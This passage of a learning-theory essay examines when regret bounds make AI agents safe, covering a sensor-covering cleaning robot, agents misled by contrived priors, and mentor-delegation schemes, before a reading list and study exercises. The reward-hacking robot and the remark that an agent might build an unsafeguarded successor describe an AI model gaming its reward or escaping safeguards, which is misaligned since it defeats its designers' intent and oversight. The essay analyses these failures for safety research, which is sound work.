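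The law leaves some slack, however. In the square-free world, an agent that always plays X loses 0.486 per step, which is 0.047 less than the guarantee. It could play Y on 23% of steps and still meet the guarantee. Sharper laws reduce this share:

| Observations that the law fixes at 0 | Length of the repeating pattern | Share of steps the agent may waste on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 and 9 | 36 | 23% |
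| Also multiples of 25 | 900 | 13% |
| Also multiples of 49 | 44,100 | 8% |

This slack explains the essay's story of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. After enough good luck that none of its laws explain, the regret bound no longer prevents the agent from touching the stove. One suggested remedy is a law that limits the average harm from everything else over some period. If that period is a fixed number of steps, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck violates the law. If it depends on γ, the class may stop being learnable. For example, testing the hypothesis that a stove burns the first 1/(1 − γ) times and makes gold after that would take up 63% of the agent's discounted life.

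### Misleading messages

Bayes-optimal policies avoid the simple triggers if the agent knows that its actions can't affect the observations and some hypothesis gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Playing Y then incurs a greater loss whatever happens. But if the agent gives some weight to hypotheses in which actions matter, a contrived prior can still mislead it.

This version of the essay's example adds numbers and keeps the same losses. For n = 64, 128, 256 and so on, the observations from step n to step 2n spell out a message in Morse code: "Play Y until step 2n, and the next n observations will all be 0." Every message is false. For each message, the agent's prior includes the hypothesis that this message is true and all earlier ones were false. Each of these hypotheses has a tenth of the weight of the one before it. Every other hypothesis makes such messages extremely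 unlikely.

When a message appears, the agent gives it a 0.9 probability of being true. Obeying costs 0.2 per step for n steps. If the message is true, obeying then saves about 0.4 per step for n steps, because about half the observations would otherwise be 1. The agent therefore obeys while

0.9 × 0.4 × γⁿ > 0.2,

that is, while n is below about 0.59/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9999 it obeys until step 8,192, and its regret is 0.11. For every γ near one the regret is at least about 0.09.

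None of the hypotheses contains a trap, because each concerns a fixed number of steps, and the class is learnable. The agent fails because the class doesn't include the world where every message is false. Laws don't solve this problem, since a prior can favour laws that force Murphy to keep such promises. A simplicity prior might help. It protects a universal predictor from being misled about a regular pattern, but whether it also protects agents that act is an open question.

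### A reward that people would not endorse

The reward can be wrong even when the hypothesis class is perfect. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is a dust sensor's reading, which is 0.9 when the robot cleans and 1 when it covers the sensor. Each step spent cleaning then adds 0.1 to the regret, so a robot with a regret of at most √T can clean on at most 10,000 of its first million steps. It must cover the sensor on the other 99%, and a stronger regret guarantee would leave even fewer steps for cleaning.

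Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, warn that a policy that is optimal for its reward might be catastrophically misaligned. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that agents in general settings will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations, and that no reward function fixed beforehand can handle them all, so a designer may not be able to solve the problem by correcting the reward in advance. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists shifts in the inputs and misspecified rewards among the reasons a model with a low training loss may act unsafely. We can infer acceptable behaviour from low regret only if we also assume that people would endorse every nearly optimal policy in every situation the agent reaches.

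### Delegating to an advisor

No agent can learn the heaven-and-hell pair alone, but someone who knows the way to heaven could help. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019), the agent may hand any step to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Each of the N hypotheses consists of a finite Markov decision process and a policy for the advisor. The theorem assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε.

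The agent uses posterior sampling with two changes. It discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold η, and it takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. In the heaven-and-hell problem, each direction is unsafe under one hypothesis, so the agent delegates its first step and the advisor takes the agent to heaven.

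The agent would lose this protection if it discarded the true hypothesis. If the N hypotheses start with equal weights, the probability that this ever happens is at most ηN, by the earlier martingale argument about posterior weights.

If η is of order (1 − γ)^{1/4}, so is normalized regret, and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^{−1/4}. At γ = 0.9999 these expressions equal 0.1 and 10, but the constants multiplying them are large. For 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that cost about 10 steps' reward, the regret bound is about 137 times (1 − γ)^{1/4}, times an unspecified constant. Even if that constant is 1, the bound is vacuous until the average lifetime exceeds about 350 million steps. The agent's parameters also depend on γ, so one policy doesn't work for all discount factors.

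### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar states

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid Bayesian inference, which is often intractable. Their agent sees an input at each step and may ask a mentor what to do. It never observes its payoff, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. They first prove that, in general, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

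The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong there about half the time, for a total of about 450,000 wrong guesses. In the proof's construction, a wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent has roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

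The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. With two actions, a finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The paper assumes *local generalization*, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar state does harm at most proportional to the distance between the states. For states described by n numbers, the argument is as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

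1. The agent asks the mentor at random times, about T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} times in all, and learns to predict the mentor's actions. It makes about T^{1/(2n+2)} wrong predictions.
2. It acts on a prediction only if the mentor chose the same action in some state within a distance of T^{−1/(n+1)}. Otherwise it asks. A wrong prediction therefore does harm of order T^{−1/(n+1)} at most.
3. Multiplying these gives a total added risk of order T^{−1/(2n+2)}, which tends to zero.
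4. A mistake can cost at most the rest of the agent's life, or T steps. Regret against the mentor is therefore of order T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.

With n = 1 and a million steps, these formulas give a risk of 0.03 and about 32,000 questions. With n = 10, they give a risk of 0.53 and about 530,000 questions, so the agent asks on more than half of its steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. The theorem also compares the agent with its mentor, so it gives no protection from a reckless mentor. Kosoy's theorem compares the agent with the optimal policy, but it covers only finitely many hypotheses and states.

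Ebtekar and Cohen use a mentor to deal with bad rewards as well as traps. Their Bayesian agent considers all computable environments, including ones with rewards as low as −M, although the true rewards lie in [0, 1]. So an agent used to good rewards considers large losses possible if it tries anything new. The mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random, less and less often.

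The agent does nearly as well as its best mentor on all but about T^{2/3} of its first T steps. This comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it doesn't count earlier irreversible losses. A separate theorem covers safety. If a program of K bits can recognize an event, and M is at least 2^{K+c} for some constant c, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. But the bound on how often the agent needs rescuing is proportional to M, so protecting against events that take ten more bits to recognize makes the bound 1,024 times larger. The agent also avoids unprecedented *good* events. It isn't computable, and it might build a successor without these safeguards.

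### In defence of regret bounds

A regret theorem states its assumptions, so we could find each failure above by asking what the reward measures, what the bound adds up and which worlds the class contains. This is a good reason to prove regret bounds. A bound also need not support a whole safety case, since *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes proofs that an algorithm meets formal criteria as one of three ingredients of Kosoy's approach. But the stated assumptions may be false, and for a system acting in the open world, nobody yet knows how to check that its class contains a true law sharp enough to prevent the failures described here.

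In the discussion below *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a defender of the theory concedes that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argues that a natural algorithm similar to UCB would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. The defender then looks for a stronger criterion that would require an agent to behave this way. One candidate is that the agent should converge to a *robustly optimal* policy, which is a limit of policies that are optimal when the law includes a little noise. With noise, Murphy can't prevent all good luck, so the policy must also act sensibly after good luck.

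The defender then finds a problem with this proposal. Several laws can be true at once, and there may be no policy that is optimal for all of them. For a law that leaves everything open, the only robustly optimal policy is to always play X. But playing X until a 0 appears and then switching to Y is robustly optimal for some sharper laws, such as one under which Y can cause more 0s. The defender tentatively concludes that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never rule out every hypothesis under which doing so helps.

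## Which books and chapters each kind of claim requires

A reader can check the hot stove argument using careful definitions and a limit, without tracking constants. Checking Kosoy's √N bound for laws given by linear equations requires concentration inequalities, convex geometry and many constants. Advice on how much to study first varies widely, mostly because the advisers have different claims in mind.

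### Three views of how much is enough

Kosoy's reading list for the learning-theoretic agenda has more than twenty books and papers, covering complexity theory, functional analysis and category theory as well as bandits and reinforcement learning. Kosoy meant it for people who want to contribute to the whole agenda, and admits to not having read every entry in full. Someone interested only in the regret bounds for laws can skip three of the eight background books, those on lambda calculus, tree automata and category theory, because the bounds don't use these subjects.

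Gelb's primer, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, is at the other extreme. It defines every term, assumes finitely many actions and observations, and moves the longer proofs to a separate page. The most advanced tools are the Heine–Borel and Tychonoff theorems, which show that the set of policies is compact. The continuity argument in *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning*, which is typical of the level, compares the probability of each history under two nearby policies. The environment contributes the same factors to both probabilities, so only the policies' factors can differ, and there are finitely many histories up to any given length. With three levers and two outcomes, there are about 73 million histories of at most ten steps. A count this large doesn't affect the limit, but it prevents the argument from giving a useful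 rate.

Gelb proves that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class, but doesn't show that bandits, for example, form such a class. Matolcsi fills this gap in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, using *Bandit Algorithms* as the main source for the classical theory. Matolcsi leaves out rates because exact regret bounds don't matter for the essay's examples. This is correct, since a policy that plays a bad action until some pattern breaks is equally worrying whether its regret on the class grows like √T or like T^{2/3}. Rates do matter for an agent with a fixed lifetime, because a class can be learnable in the limit even if every agent with γ = 0.9999 has high regret on some environment in it.

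Even the limit theorem for infra-bandits needs one tool the primer doesn't cover, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality or something similar. The right preparation for limit claims is therefore the primer plus a chapter or two on probability.

### What readers caught

The comments on Gelb's posts give some idea of what modest preparation makes possible. Gelb's primer says that the total variation metric comes from the Euclidean norm. A reader pointed out that it comes from half the 1-norm, the sum of absolute differences. The compactness proof still works because both norms give the same notion of convergence, but in a proof about rates the slip could cause a serious error. For example, if one distribution is uniform over 100 outcomes and another is uniform over half of them, their total variation distance is 0.5 but their Euclidean distance is only 0.1.

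Another reader noticed that the formula for total loss made each step's loss depend only on the latest observation, although Gelb had defined loss for whole histories. That formula can't express a world where action Y loses 1 whatever the agent observes. Someone else found that the probabilities of histories, as first written, didn't add up to one.

The subtlest correction concerns the sequel on credal sets, where Gelb described the deterministic policies as a subset of a product space. With two actions, one possible observation and two steps, there are eight ways to assign an action to every history. But an agent that starts with action 1 never reaches the history that starts with action 2, so its plan for that history makes no difference. The eight assignments therefore describe only four policies, and the right space is a quotient that treats assignments as equal if they agree on every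 history the agent can reach. This quotient is still compact. The same reader also claimed, mistakenly, that every open set in the product is a product of sets. In the product of two two-point sets, {(0, 0), (1, 1)} is open but isn't a product.

All of this requires a first course in analysis or topology and the habit of trying tiny examples. That habit is enough to discover that Kosoy's quoted lower bound fails for a bandit with one arm, but not to find the wrong constant in Appel and Kosoy's bound for linear laws, which appears only at the end of a long proof.

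### Claims and tools

For each kind of claim, the table lists what a reader should be able to prove without help and what they can leave to experts.

| Claim | Be able to prove | Take on trust | Chapters in Lattimore and Szepesvári | Other reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable in the limit | Finite-subset theorem; Bayes-optimal policies learn learnable classes; Azuma–Hoeffding | Tychonoff's theorem | 3, 5, 6 | Gelb's and Matolcsi's posts |
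| Rates for infra-bandits with finitely many arms | UCB's bound; √(KT) lower bound | Removal of the logarithm from UCB's rate | 7, 11, 13–15 | Slivkins, chapters 1, 2 and 6 |
| Linear imprecise bandits | Confidence-ellipsoid bound; the role of the sine S | John's ellipsoid theorem; how fast cuts shrink a convex set | 19, 20, 24 | Kosoy, sections 4 to 6 |
| DEC bounds | DEC of a K-armed bandit; the E2D regret bound; the bettor's supermartingale | Minimax theorem; covering-number estimates | 14, 15 | Foster and Rakhlin, chapters 4 and 6; Appel and Kosoy |
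| Universal agents | r ≤ B/w; the dogmatic prior | Convergence of Bayesian predictions | 34 | Hutter; Leike's thesis |

A reader can reasonably trust a result if the proof that cites it uses only its conclusion and its conditions are easy to check. John's theorem is a good example. Kosoy uses it to replace an awkward norm on the Z-dimensional parameter space with a Euclidean one, which introduces a factor of √Z. The proof also uses the geometric fact that each useful cycle of IUCB removes at least 1/e², or about 14%, of the remaining volume in some set of directions. From these two facts, arithmetic shows that there are at most about 6.9·Z² ln(ZR/δ) useful cycles, where δ is the width below which the algorithm can ignore what remains. With Z = 10, R = 1 and δ = 0.001, that is about 6,300 cycles.

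Readers need to know the proof of Azuma–Hoeffding because authors often adapt the inequality to random pull counts, supermartingales and bounds that hold at all times, and a reader who knows only the statement can't tell whether an adaptation is valid.

Claims about Markov decision processes also need chapter 38, where Lattimore and Szepesvári prove an upper and a lower bound.

### The gaps in Kosoy's selection

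Kosoy especially recommends four parts of *Bandit Algorithms*: II (stochastic bandits), III (adversarial bandits), V (contextual and linear bandits) and VIII (problems beyond bandits). These don't include Part IV, on lower bounds, or Part VII, which contains the chapters on Bayesian bandits and Thompson sampling.

Despite the omission, the selection still covers some lower bounds. According to the table of contents, chapters 24 and 25 in Part V are entirely about them, and chapters 37 and 38 in Part VIII each contain a section on them. But the proofs in chapter 24 use the divergence between two bandits, which the book introduces in chapters 14 and 15, so anyone who follows the selection will see the method applied before learning it. Kosoy also recommends chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory*, which explains KL divergence but not how to use it to prove a lower bound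 on a policy's regret.

Kosoy's work goes beyond the selection. The thesis proves lower bounds that show how regret depends on R and S. It also quotes a theorem on adversarial linear bandits from chapter 27, in Part VI, which the list omits. For ordinary bandits, it quotes a lower bound of √(KN)/10 for rewards between −1 and 1 (or √(KN)/20 for rewards between 0 and 1). This bound comes from section 3 of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, but the list recommends only sections 1, 2 and 5. Delegative reinforcement learning is a form of posterior sampling, the subject of chapter 36.

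The four recommended parts come to about 217 pages in the print edition. Filling the gaps they leave takes only 52 more pages, in chapters 5, 13, 14, 15 and 36.

### The other books

*Bandit Algorithms* is the best single book. Every chapter but the first ends with exercises, and chapters 2 and 3 review the measure-theoretic probability that the rest assumes. The free online edition has the same content as the printed one, with small errors corrected. Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that the page numbers differ, so citing theorems by number is safer.

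Slivkins is easier to start with. The book is free, needs only basic probability and algorithms, includes hints for its exercises, and reaches lower bounds in chapter 2 and Thompson sampling in chapter 3. It has much less on linear bandits and confidence ellipsoids. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey is shorter than either and good for looking up a proof, but it has no exercises. Valko's *Books & Tutorials* links to free copies of the survey and *Bandit Algorithms*. For Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), it links only to the publisher's page and a search engine, but the book is still worth finding in a library. Kosoy recommends chapter 7, on repeated games. Chapter 9, on prediction with logarithmic loss, is good preparation for Appel and Kosoy's prediction market.

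For online convex optimization, either Elad Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (second edition, 2022) or Francesco Orabona's *A Modern Introduction to Online Learning* is enough. Both are free and have exercises. Hazan's is gentler, while Orabona's gives more detail on algorithms that need no tuning. Neither is essential for laws, except as background to Exp3 and minimax arguments.

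Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* is about supervised learning. Chapter 7 is the most relevant here because it covers nonuniform learnability, the textbook concept closest to learnability in the limit. A free copy is available for personal use.

*Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, by Agarwal and co-authors, is a free draft for readers who already know some probability and linear algebra. It concentrates on episodic and discounted problems, so chapter 38 of *Bandit Algorithms* or the original paper is a better source for the diameter and UCRL2. Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* is also free, has exercises, and develops the DEC starting from small bandits. Kosoy instead lists a research paper on the DEC, which is much harder to start with.

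Two other entries on Kosoy's list have newer editions or successors. The fifth edition of Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples* moved martingales from chapter 5 to chapter 4, but Kosoy recommends chapters 4 to 6, which include them either way. Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* has a more accessible successor, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt.

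Valko lists Lattimore's online course materials for *Bandit Algorithms*, which include exercises and implementations. Szepesvári's course on the theory of reinforcement learning has public notes and recordings. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Suggested Readings*, for a 2015 course, links to lecture notes by Peter Bartlett, Hazan, Alexander Rakhlin and others. This list predates *Bandit Algorithms* and is more useful for statistical learning than for bandits. Kosoy's lectures on the agenda, recorded for trainees in winter 2024, make most sense after the first stage below.

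### A study order with test problems

Each stage ends with a problem and its answer. Someone who can derive the answer is ready to move on.

1. Start with limits and definitions, using Gelb's and Matolcsi's posts. *Add a third action, "wait", to the heaven-and-hell pair. Each wait loses 1 and, with probability q, reveals the way to heaven. The class contains both environments for q = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Is it learnable?* Yes, because an agent that waits for the answer needs 1/q steps on average, a vanishing share of its life. But it isn't uniformly learnable. For every γ there is a q so small that waiting uses up nearly the whole lifetime, and an agent that guesses goes to hell at least half the time in one of the two environments.

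2. Next come upper bounds, from chapters 5 to 7 and 11 of *Bandit Algorithms*. *A law guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 at every pull. If the law is true, how likely is an average of 0.35 or less after 1,000 pulls?* At most e^{−5}, or 0.7%, whatever Murphy does. The same number bounds the chance that the total reward is ever 50 below the guaranteed total during those pulls.

3. Then read chapters 13 to 15 on lower bounds. *How many pulls does it take to tell a lever that pays with probability 0.7 from one that pays with probability 0.6, if the two error probabilities may add up to at most 0.1?* The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives at least 75. *What if the hypotheses are the laws "between 0.5 and 0.65" and "between 0.6 and 0.8"?* No number is enough, because Murphy can use 0.62 under both. This doesn't force any maximin regret, since 0.62 is above both guarantees.

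4. For linear laws, read chapters 19, 20 and 24, then Kosoy's thesis. *A line passes 0.8 from the centre of a disc of radius 1. What is its sine S?* It is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. An average outcome at distance ε from the line is therefore within about 2.7ε of a permitted mean.

5. The DEC comes after that, from Foster and Rakhlin and then Appel and Kosoy. *Two levers both have an estimated reward of 0.5, and γ is 10. What is the DEC for squared error, and how does the opponent achieve it?* The agent pulls each lever half the time, and the opponent sets the true means to 0.55 and 0.45, for a value of 0.025.

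6. Universal agents need only the first stage and some probability, so a reader can take them earlier. *One lever always pays 1 and another always pays 0. At each step t, an agent decides with probability 1/t² to pull the bad lever ten times in a row, and otherwise pulls the good one. Is it strongly asymptotically optimal here?* Yes. The probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent starts only finitely many such runs. For the same reason, this would be a bad way to explore an unknown environment.
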